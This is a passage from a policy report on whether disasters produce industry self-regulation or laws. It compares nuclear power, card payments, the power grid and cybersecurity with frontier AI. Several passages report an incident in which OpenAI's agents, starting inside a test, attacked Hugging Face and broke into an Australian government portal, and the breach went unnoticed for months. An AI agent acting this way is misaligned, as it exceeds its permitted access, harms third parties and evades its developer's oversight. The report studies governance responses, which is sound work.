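| **CrowdStrike, 2024** | A security company's faulty update disabled about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights | $5.4 billion to large US companies, by an insurer's estimate |

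Three Mile Island also cost billions of dollars and killed nobody directly, so at least three of these incidents belong in the same class. People in the industry spoke of them as disasters too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called SolarWinds the largest and most sophisticated attack the world had ever seen.

### Warnings and reviews without inspections

In 1998, President Clinton called for centres where companies could warn one another about attacks. Banks opened one of the first in 1999, and other industries followed. A centre can tell a member that criminals are attacking its competitors, but it does not normally check whether the member has acted on the warning. INPO also circulates warnings, but its evaluators then visit the plants to check what they have done in response.

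The legal basis for this sharing is fragile. A 2015 law gave companies an antitrust exemption and other protections when they share information about cyber threats. It expired in September 2025, and Congress renewed it the following February, but only until 30 September 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Brown credits the law with helping companies and the FBI contain Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers who had got into American telephone networks. This is evidence that sharing helps companies respond to attacks, but persuading them to spend money on prevention is harder. The information-sharing centre for state and local governments has lost its federal funding, and a Senate bill would give it $50 million a year (Edwards, 2026, *Senate Bill Seeks to Restore Funding for Cyber Information-Sharing Program*).

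The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. Government and private experts served on it and reported on major incidents, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. President Biden had ordered its creation after the SolarWinds attack and told it to review that attack first, but it never did. It instead investigated a flaw in widely used software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 break-in to Microsoft email accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*.

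The review board's 2024 report on Microsoft found that the company could have prevented the break-in and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft announced soon afterwards that it would tie part of its top executives' pay to security. A blunt report from informed outsiders could evidently push a very large company to act, much as INPO's letter pushed the board of Philadelphia Electric. But the review board could not compel anyone to give it evidence, and it examined companies only after something had gone wrong.

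In January 2025, the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Salt Typhoon's access to nine telecoms companies. He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported. A group of senators asked the department to reinstate the board, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). Member companies fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so a government official could not have closed it this way.

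Two bills would create a replacement. Senator Ed Markey's would set up a board of five members, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, who could subpoena witnesses and investigate near misses as well as successful attacks, as Johnson (2026) describes in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. Companies could report near misses anonymously, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The other bill, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in November 2026, would put a board with no enforcement powers inside the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Either board could explain failures to the public better than the companies do, but it would not be an industry body, and it would not routinely inspect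 companies or punish careless ones.

### A proposed INPO for the power grid

Three former officials, including Michael Hayden, who had run both the CIA and the National Security Agency, proposed copying INPO. In *Cybersecurity and the North American Electric Grid*, Hayden, Hébert and Tierney (2014) called on electricity companies to found an Institute for Electric Grid Cybersecurity. The institute, funded by its members, would write performance criteria, evaluate individual facilities against them, analyse attacks and train staff. They urged the industry to act before a serious attack forced it to respond in a hurry, which in effect meant organizing in response to a forecast.

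Hayden and colleagues made an argument that resembled the Kemeny Commission's after Three Mile Island. The electric grid already had some mandatory federal security standards, but in their view these encouraged companies to aim for compliance and could not keep pace with new threats.

They also expected free riding, because a company that secures its part of the grid protects its neighbours as well. Infosecurity Magazine quotes their warning that companies will spend too little because they can't capture those wider benefits. To encourage companies to take part, they proposed that Congress limit the legal liability of those that did well in the institute's evaluations, and that the government back private insurers until the market for cyber insurance matured.

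The main obstacle they saw was the number and variety of companies involved. INPO's members all build or run nuclear plants, whereas the roughly 3,200 American utilities that distribute electricity range from large private companies to rural cooperatives. Members this numerous and varied might struggle to agree on good practice or to put pressure on one another.

American utilities never founded an equivalent of INPO for cybersecurity, even after hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, which proved that an attack on a grid was possible. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Bipartisan Senate Energy Bill Reflects Many of BPC's Electric Grid Priorities* compares the think tank's ideas with a 2015 energy bill, but that bill did not become law.

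This counts somewhat against the view that an expected catastrophe can replace a past one, but there are other possible explanations. Congress never offered the rewards that Hayden and colleagues had recommended, and the existing federal standards may have made another body seem unnecessary.

### Card payments, the nearest exception

Payment card security does have strict private rules with penalties. Any business that takes card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese company JCB agreed on the first version in December 2004 to replace their separate rules. The standard requires businesses to protect stored card numbers, limit which employees can see them, and test their security regularly.

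The standard did not follow a single founding disaster. Fraud had grown with online shopping, and Visa had introduced its own security rules by 2001. The first very large theft came to light six months after the common standard appeared, when CardSystems, a payment processor, disclosed that thieves had put about 40 million card accounts at risk. Visa and American Express said they would stop letting CardSystems handle their cards, and another company bought it within months.

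The card networks enforce the standard through contracts. A shop can accept Visa cards only through a bank or other company that has a contract with Visa. If the shop breaks the rules, Visa can penalize the bank, which passes the penalty on to the shop. After a theft of card data, the shop may also have to pay for fraud and replacement cards.

Suppose that weak security at a shop causes $300,000 a year in expected fraud, of which the shop would normally bear $20,000 and the banks that issued the cards the rest. Better security would prevent all of it and cost $100,000. The shop has no financial reason to pay for better security. If its contract makes it reimburse the banks, the shop saves $200,000 a year by doing so. (These numbers are invented.)

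The standard passes the tests for demands and sanctions, but inspection is uneven. Outside assessors usually examine the largest merchants every year, while most small ones assess themselves by questionnaire. Merchants also choose and pay their outside assessors, so the assessors have some reason to be lenient.

The evidence on whether the standard works is mixed. Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of 40 million cards from it. Verizon, whose consultants assess companies against the standard, reported that only 28 percent of the organizations it checked in 2019 were still fully compliant between their yearly assessments. But thefts might have been much worse without the standard, and nobody can test this by comparing similar shops with and without it, because it covers everyone who takes cards.

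A later change gives better evidence that penalties work. From October 2015, American shops without chip-card readers generally had to pay for counterfeit-card fraud that a reader would have prevented. Previously, card issuers had usually paid. Visa reported that by the end of 2018, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76 percent at shops that had installed the readers. The chips stopped the fraud, and some criminals moved online, but the threat of paying gave shops a reason to buy the readers. Visa had announced the change in 2011, before the theft at Target, so the theft cannot have prompted it.

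The card standard is only partly self-regulation, since five networks wrote it mainly for other businesses to follow. It resembles the chemical manufacturers' audits of their distributors in this respect.

### Testing the explanations

One common explanation for why cybersecurity has no INPO is that attackers take the blame for incidents. After a reactor accident, the public blames the operator. When Russian intelligence breaks into a company, the company can present itself as a victim, and officials focus on Russia. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy puts action against adversaries first and promises companies lighter compliance burdens, according to Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries*.

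Having somebody else to blame probably reduces the pressure on companies, but it can't be the main reason they have not organized. Card networks penalize shops that thieves steal from, even though the thieves are attackers too. The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker and still produced no inspection body.

The variety of industries among the victims matters more, because companies in unrelated industries struggle to police one another as equals. NotPetya hit shipping, drug and parcel companies, which share no trade association and would not know how to inspect one another. Two senators told the White House in November 2026 that it could not rely on individual companies to solve a problem spanning the whole digital economy, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). But a business that companies in different industries all depend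 on can still impose rules on them. The payment card standard, for example, binds hotels, petrol stations and online shops, which have just as little in common.

Cybersecurity companies' reputations also depend much less on one another than chemical companies' did after Bhopal. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, the company's shares fell by about 11 percent, while its competitor SentinelOne's rose by about 8 percent. One day's prices are weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because a customer who leaves one security company usually needs another. In card payments, by contrast, a theft of card data from one shop costs the banks that issued the cards and may make shoppers nervous about using cards anywhere. This gave the card networks a common loss to prevent, though the shops had none.

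The payment card security standard supports the explanation that software makers bear too little liability. Card contracts make a careless shop pay for losses that would otherwise fall on banks, whereas software licences usually limit what the maker owes customers when a product fails, often to roughly what the customer paid. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023 for allegedly misleading investors about its security, but a judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025.

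The last explanation is that cybersecurity has no common insurer that can leave a firm without cover by refusing it. Nuclear utilities share an insurer, NEIL, but many competing insurers sell cyber cover, so a company that dislikes one insurer's conditions can try another. Hayden and colleagues found in 2014 that cyber cover for utilities was limited and often expensive, partly because insurers had little data on past losses and feared many claims from a single attack.

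The United States has no general cybersecurity agency with the power to make and enforce rules (Streich 2022, *(Re-)Configuring Federal Cybersecurity Regulation*). *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland* attributes the poor handling of the SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare incidents to overlapping jurisdictions and gaps in policy.

The card standard shows that organizations other than insurers and regulators can have the power to shut a firm out. A shop that loses access to Visa and Mastercard loses much of its trade. The networks lost money through other firms' carelessness and could refuse to deal with those firms, a combination missing from most of cybersecurity. But a single case cannot show whether the networks' losses or their power over shops mattered more.

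### Where frontier AI differs

| | Most of cybersecurity | Card payments | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets the blame** | Usually an outside attacker | A thief, but the shop also pays | People who misuse a model, or its developer |
| **Firms to organize** | Many thousands, in unlike industries | Five networks, which bind millions of shops | A few similar developers |
| **Harm to rivals** | Seldom | Banks and networks share the losses | Unclear |
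| **Liability** | Little, under most software licences | Set by contract | Largely untested |
| **Who can shut a firm out** | Usually nobody | The networks | Nobody yet |

Frontier AI has two clear advantages over cybersecurity. Its developers are few and similar, as the nuclear utilities were, and a failure can often be traced to a named model and its developer. For example, OpenAI could not present itself as the victim of the attack on Hugging Face, because its own agents had carried it out.

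Tracing a failure still depends on somebody noticing and reporting it. Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June 2026, and that the company did not learn of it until August. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox. AI companies also largely control investigations into their own incidents, including what outside evaluators may examine. Failures are even harder to trace when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

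It isn't clear whether one AI developer's failure would hurt the others. Russell expects a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to turn the public against all AI, but after a smaller failure customers might simply move to a competitor, as CrowdStrike's customers could. The effect on other developers probably depends largely on whether people see the failure as one company's mistake or as a danger of the technology.

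Frontier AI resembles the rest of cybersecurity mainly in that no outsider can exclude a careless firm. The White House order of June 2026 lets developers show officials new models before release and calls for a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but it rules out compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer can ignore this arrangement without losing anything, which is also the weakness of the information-sharing centres.

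*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes to compare ways of protecting AI systems from theft and misuse. It concludes that a security regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and enforcement, and works less well when any of these is weak. It rates an industry-led certificate for AI developers "medium-low" for both security and likely compliance, because a developer that stayed out would risk little except its reputation.

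They gave a "medium" rating to a scheme that would require developers to meet security standards before selling to the federal government. The ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements, but the difference between them fits the history of card payments. The government would have a role similar to Visa's, because developers want to keep it as a customer and it can refuse to deal with them. It would have less power than Visa, though, because a developer with enough private customers could give up federal contracts and ignore the standards.

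Companies that rent computing power to AI developers could also refuse to serve those that failed an inspection. That would hurt a developer more than losing one customer. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run the largest such businesses, also develop AI models or own shares in companies that do, so a developer could reasonably suspect them of using safety rules to hold back a competitor.

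## Whether disasters lead to laws or to industry bodies

Disasters often prompt laws as well as industry bodies. This complicates the claim that disasters produce effective self-regulation, because the law may be responsible for any improvement, or may leave the industry body with little to do. A law can bind every AI developer, whereas customers and suppliers can discipline a careless one only if it needs them.

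### When a disaster moves a legislature

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why legislatures ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his account as three streams that usually run separately. People must see a problem, somebody must have a solution ready, and the politics must be favourable. The politics depend on who governs, what interest groups want and how officials read the public mood. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens, and supporters of a change have a short time to push it through.

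A disaster draws attention to a problem, but someone still has to write a bill, and the same people still control the legislature. Kingdon called such an event a focusing event, and Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, defined the term precisely enough to test the idea. Under his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, mainly to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

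Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress. Three Mile Island, whose effects were harder to see, had less concrete results because nuclear politics was already polarized. So Three Mile Island produced the best example of industry self-regulation but did fairly little to prompt legislation.

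Organized experts also influence the response to a disaster. According to student notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland found that earthquakes led to debate about preventing damage, while hurricanes led mostly to debate about relief. He attributed the difference to a cohesive coalition of earthquake experts, who had something to propose besides paying for repairs.

DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event seldom creates an opportunity to change policy, and that experience of several is more likely to. They also warn that attention can make a bitter dispute worse. School shootings dominate the news but often lead to no change in the law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. And a law passed after a disaster doesn't prove that legislators learned anything, since many such laws just give existing programmes more money.

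### Seven disasters and what followed

| Disaster | Public response | Time taken | Proposal already available | Industry's own arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937** | US drug law, 1938 | 8 months | A bill from 1933 | No new body |
| **Bhopal, 1984** | US chemical disclosure law, 1986 | 22 months | State and city disclosure laws | Responsible Care |
| **Exxon Valdez, 1989** | US oil spill law, 1990 | 17 months | Bills blocked for 14 years | An environmental code and a clean-up company |
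| **Enron, 2001** | US accounting law, 2002 | 8 months | Earlier plans to restrict auditors | Accountants stopped policing audits of listed companies |
| **North American blackout, 2003** | US energy law, 2005 | 24 months | A plan from the late 1990s | The existing standards body gained legal force |
| **Deepwater Horizon, 2010** | New US agencies and rules, but no major safety law | 18 months | INPO as a model | Center for Offshore Safety |
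| **Rana Plaza, 2013** | Amended Bangladeshi labour law | 3 months | A draft agreement from 2012 | Bangladesh Accord |

These cases are famous partly because a law or an industry body followed them, so they can't show how often a disaster leads to a law. They are more useful for working out why the responses differed.

After disasters, legislators mostly passed bills that had already been drafted. In autumn 1937, an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The law did not require the company to test the mixture first. Inspectors could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which meant that it should have contained alcohol. A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe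 before selling it, and the bill became law in June 1938.

The 1986 disclosure law, which created the national register of toxic releases, also had models to copy, because Philadelphia and New Jersey had passed laws before Bhopal giving residents a right to know about local chemicals. Congress had argued about oil spills for so long before the Exxon Valdez ran aground that members knew the options. The law it passed in 1990 made spillers pay more, required plans for responding to spills, and phased in double hulls for tankers.

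Several of these disasters also came before or after a similar event. Union Carbide's West Virginia plant had a leak eight months after Bhopal. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, but the accounting bill's prospects were uncertain until June 2002, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted to an even larger fraud. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 within three weeks. This fits the finding that policy windows open through repeated experience, and it makes the founding disaster harder to identify.

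### When the regulator already has the power

A legislature has less to do if a regulator can already act. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could issue new requirements and shut plants without waiting for Congress. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history, the Interior Department similarly used its existing powers. It broke up the agency that had both collected drilling revenue and policed drilling safety, and it made oil companies adopt safety management systems. The House passed a drilling bill in July 2010, but the Senate never did.

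The presidential commission on the spill wanted the industry to create a safety institute like INPO. It warned against putting the institute inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, because the association lobbied against regulation. The industry put its Center for Offshore Safety there anyway, in 2011. The Center collects data on incidents, shares good practices and accredits the auditors who check companies' safety systems. A federal rule requires those audits. But the Center does not send its own teams to rate each company's rigs, and a company that performs poorly has much less to fear from it than a nuclear utility has from INPO.

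So a serious accident, a presidential commission, an existing regulator and a working model were not enough to produce a second INPO. Oil companies compete with one another, and their managers had less reason to think that a rival's accident could end the whole business. The government did suspend deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for several months, which punished careful and careless companies alike, but they could resume drilling afterwards.

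Bangladesh had the opposite problem, a government that could not reliably inspect its clothing factories. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Three weeks later foreign clothing brands were signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings. The brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from any factory that refused to carry them out. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case.

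The speed was possible because labour groups had written a similar agreement before the collapse. Two companies had signed it in 2012, but it needed four to take effect. As with the drug bill, a proposal already existed when the disaster created support for it.

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to sign, partly because they feared lawsuits at home. They formed a separate alliance, which also inspected factories and required repairs but gave unions no comparable power to enforce the members' promises. The same disaster, in the same industry, therefore produced two bodies of different strength within three months. Companies' willingness to accept an outside enforcer can explain the difference, and that willingness depended on how each company weighed its legal risks and how much pressure it faced from unions and customers.

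### Few firms and fast action

Olson's argument about small groups suggests that industries with few firms should organize best, but these cases give it only modest support. The Accord bound more than 200 brands, while the five very large accounting firms that audited most big American companies reviewed each other's work but failed to police one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review at about the time Enron collapsed. Each firm knew that another would soon be reviewing it, and none had much to gain from a harsh report. A body with few members is easier to organize, but its members can also be more reluctant to offend one another.

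Acting quickly after a disaster helps an industry keep some control over the regulation that follows. Nuclear utilities announced INPO three months after the Three Mile Island accident, before the presidential commission had reported. The chairman of the SEC proposed a new private body to oversee auditors in January 2002, but it did not yet exist when WorldCom's fraud came to light. Congress then created its own body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Accountants may hold only two of its five seats, and the SEC oversees it.

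An industry's speed does not fully explain whether it keeps control of its rules, which also depends on what the legislature does in the meantime. American chemical companies took nearly five years to ratify Responsible Care, and Congress passed the disclosure law three years before they did. But that law required companies to publish their emissions and did not regulate how they ran their plants, which left plenty of room for an industry programme.

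### Whether laws replace industry bodies or strengthen them

If self-regulation and law are substitutes, an industry that organizes well should be able to avoid a law. American electricity companies seemed to do this in the 1960s. A blackout in November 1965 cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. In 1967 federal officials proposed a law on grid reliability, but Congress did not pass it, and in 1968 the industry founded a council to write voluntary standards. That council is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

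Voluntary standards lasted for almost 40 years. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio spread and left about 50 million people without power. Investigators found that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow too close to its lines and had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC could not fine it. NERC itself had been asking Congress for enforcement powers since the late 1990s. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided them, and the standards became compulsory in 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

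An essay for CEPA, a think tank, explains that Congress left the work with NERC rather than giving it to officials. NERC still writes and enforces the standards, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can ask for new ones. The essay recommends this arrangement as a model for AI and suggests that developers might come to see it as the lesser of two evils.

NERC is an unusually clean comparison because it regulated the same industry both with and without legal force. On the tests of substantive self-regulation, the law supplied sanctions and made inspections compulsory. But it did not remove the industry's influence over what the standards demanded, and even a body with legal force may wait for a disaster before it makes its members spend money. After a cold spell cut power in Texas in February 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that power stations prepare for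 winter, but no compulsory national standard followed. In February 2021 another freeze left more than four million Texas homes and businesses without power, and more than 200 people died. Regulators approved the first compulsory cold-weather standards that August.

Until 2002, accounting's history was much like the grid's. The profession set up its system of mutual reviews in 1977, when congressional investigators were criticizing auditors, and avoided a law for 25 years. Congress then replaced the system after it failed.

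These cases suggest that weak industry bodies can take the place of laws for a long time, while strong ones usually need public power behind them. NERC got its power to impose sanctions from a statute, as the brokers' association did in 1938, and INPO relies on a government regulator that can close a plant. The Bangladesh Accord is the main exception. It had no effective regulator behind it, but it was a contract that courts could enforce, and the unions had strong reasons to use it. An industry body can therefore be strong without a new law if someone outside the industry can make its members keep their commitments.

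Government power over an industry makes self-regulation effective only if the law attaches some consequence to the industry body's findings, and no law did that for Responsible Care.

In NERC's case, the law made more difference than the industry's ability to organize. Industries that can build strong bodies may also be the ones that can persuade legislators to give them legal powers, and NERC did lobby for its own law. But it had asked for several years without success, and its standards were unenforceable during that time.

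### AI laws before and after July 2026

American states began to regulate frontier AI without a focusing event. The obvious candidate for one, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came later, in July 2026.

| Measure | Timing | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Signed September 2025 | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | Sets similar duties |
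| **Connecticut SB 5** | Passed in spring 2026 | Covers internal risk reporting and protects whistleblowers |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Enacted 2026, probably written before the attack | Requires yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | Signed September 2026, after the attack | Set up voluntary assessments and a register of auditors |
| **Federal frontier safety bills** | Not law by early December 2026 | Would require audits, incident reports or the ability to shut systems down |

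California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as the "weaker sequel" that followed their report. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

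Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 requires companies to disclose evidence about risks, and that evidence can guide later laws. The disclosures supply what Kingdon calls indicators, routine measures of a problem that legislators can follow between disasters. DeLeo and colleagues found that indicators that accumulate quickly can force an issue onto the agenda much as a sudden disaster does.

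New York and Illinois adopted California's approach. Illinois went further than the others by requiring outside audits, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Its law is the hardest to date relative to the attack. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its regular session by the end of May, but governors often sign bills in the summer, so the text was probably written before the attack, even if the bill was signed after it.

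Some state attempts failed, and Utah's failed because of politics. HB 286 would have required published safety plans and incident reports. In February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

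These state laws are good evidence that legislators can act on a forecast. They mostly ask developers to write down what they do and report what goes wrong, which costs a company much less than holding back a product. Audits are more demanding, but Illinois gives developers until 2028 to prepare.

California's SB 813 fits the pattern in which a proposal already exists when an event creates a chance to pass it. The state senate passed it 31 to 7 in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a 1 July hearing, lists support from AI safety groups and opposition from technology trade associations. The version before the committee would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for auditors. Newsom signed a different version on 9 September. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, cited new warnings about AI agents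 in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The attack may have helped SB 813 become law, but the law does not make its safety assessments compulsory.

### The stalled federal bills

Congress also had a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day. In return, the bill would have barred states for three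 years from regulating how companies build AI models.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident.

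The Kill Switch Act may not cover the kind of event that preceded it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". But the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Legislators who adopt a ready-made solution can end up with one poorly suited to the last disaster, though this bill's sponsors still have time to amend it.

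Neither bill had become law by early December. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December. Instead, he and Trahan, his co-author on the act, came to disagree over the states' powers. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

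The states' powers are the main obstacle because the industry mainly wants a federal law to replace 50 sets of rules with one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against the three-year version in June 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress leaves stricter state laws in place, developers have less reason to support the bill.

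It is too early to conclude that the attack failed to produce a federal law, because fewer than five months had passed and the quickest American laws in the table took eight months. The politics also changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters cared about rogue agents rather than electricity bills. President Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes, and his administration has preferred voluntary measures such as the White House accord that developers signed in September.

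The attack also resembles Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez. It left no damage that people could see on television, and it came during a partisan fight over who should regulate AI. Based on Birkland's work, we would expect a slow and limited response from Congress. Such a response mattered less after Three Mile Island because the NRC already had the power to act. No federal agency has similar power over frontier AI.

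The details of any federal law would matter a great deal for a body such as SAFA. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to undergo review by independent verification organizations. California's SB 813 sets up similar organizations but lets developers decide whether to use them. A private body could write good standards under either law, but under California's, a developer that expected to fail could choose not to be assessed, much as FirstEnergy could ignore the grid council's rules before 2005.

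## How long self-regulation lasts as the disaster recedes

A body that firms can leave or ignore lasts only as long as they want it to. If they want it because a disaster frightened them, their commitment should weaken as the people who remember the disaster retire and new firms enter. Nuclear power offers the longest test. Three Mile Island happened 47 years ago, and every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. But in 2026 several companies developing new reactors were reluctant to join.

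### How fast organisations forget

Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examines rocket launches, where success and failure are easy to tell apart. It covers more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. A year later, they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success.

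If knowledge kept fading at the same rate, an organisation would retain about 31 percent of a failure's lessons after 10 years and 7 percent after 23. But Madsen and Desai measured how well organisations launch rockets, not how willing companies are to keep funding a safety body.

Even the yearly figures are doubtful. Many studies of this kind, including Madsen and Desai's, predict the next outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies the usual method to random data in which each attempt has a 1 percent chance of failing and nobody learns anything, and the results still show strong evidence of learning. Suppose 80 successes come before one failure and 120 before the next. Each failure comes at the end of its run, when the total of successes is highest for that run. Successes therefore appear to make failure more likely, and each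 failure appears to bring the risk back down.

The same paper uses a method that avoids this problem on about 111,000 American liver transplants, and finds no direct evidence of learning. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, slightly more likely to die too. The critics did not rerun the rocket data, and differences in Madsen and Desai's model may reduce the error, but the figures of 89 and 34 percent still shouldn't carry much weight.

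Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that firms swing between safety and other goals. They developed the idea from NASA, which lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on drug companies. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw an unsafe drug, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). These companies then applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Their caution faded over time. The researchers blame staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, investors and complacency after a long period without errors.

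Patents and trials measure a company's priorities only indirectly. After withdrawing a drug, a company may run more trials because its regulator wants them, then stop when the regulator is satisfied, even though it hasn't forgotten the withdrawal.

Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, find in a simulation that uses no new data that a firm that is good at safety has fewer failures to learn from. This is a difficulty for INPO, because the better it does its job, the fewer people in the industry have ever seen a serious accident.

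Near misses could fill the gap, but organisations tend to treat them as successes. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission went well, and NASA did little to investigate. A few months later, insulation struck Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then recommended 29 changes. Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for large ones (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

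### The hole at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy, the utility whose overgrown trees helped cause the 2003 blackout, also ran Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers there found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water, where it helped control the reaction, had leaked and eaten through the lid as far as a thin steel lining, which was all that still held in the high-pressure water. Nobody was hurt, but GAO called it the most serious safety issue the industry had faced since Three Mile Island.

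There had been signs for years. The plant's air coolers had once gone several years without cleaning, but workers had to clean them nine times in 1999, according to Nuclear Engineering International. FirstEnergy later said that its staff had noticed the individual problems but not their "collective significance".

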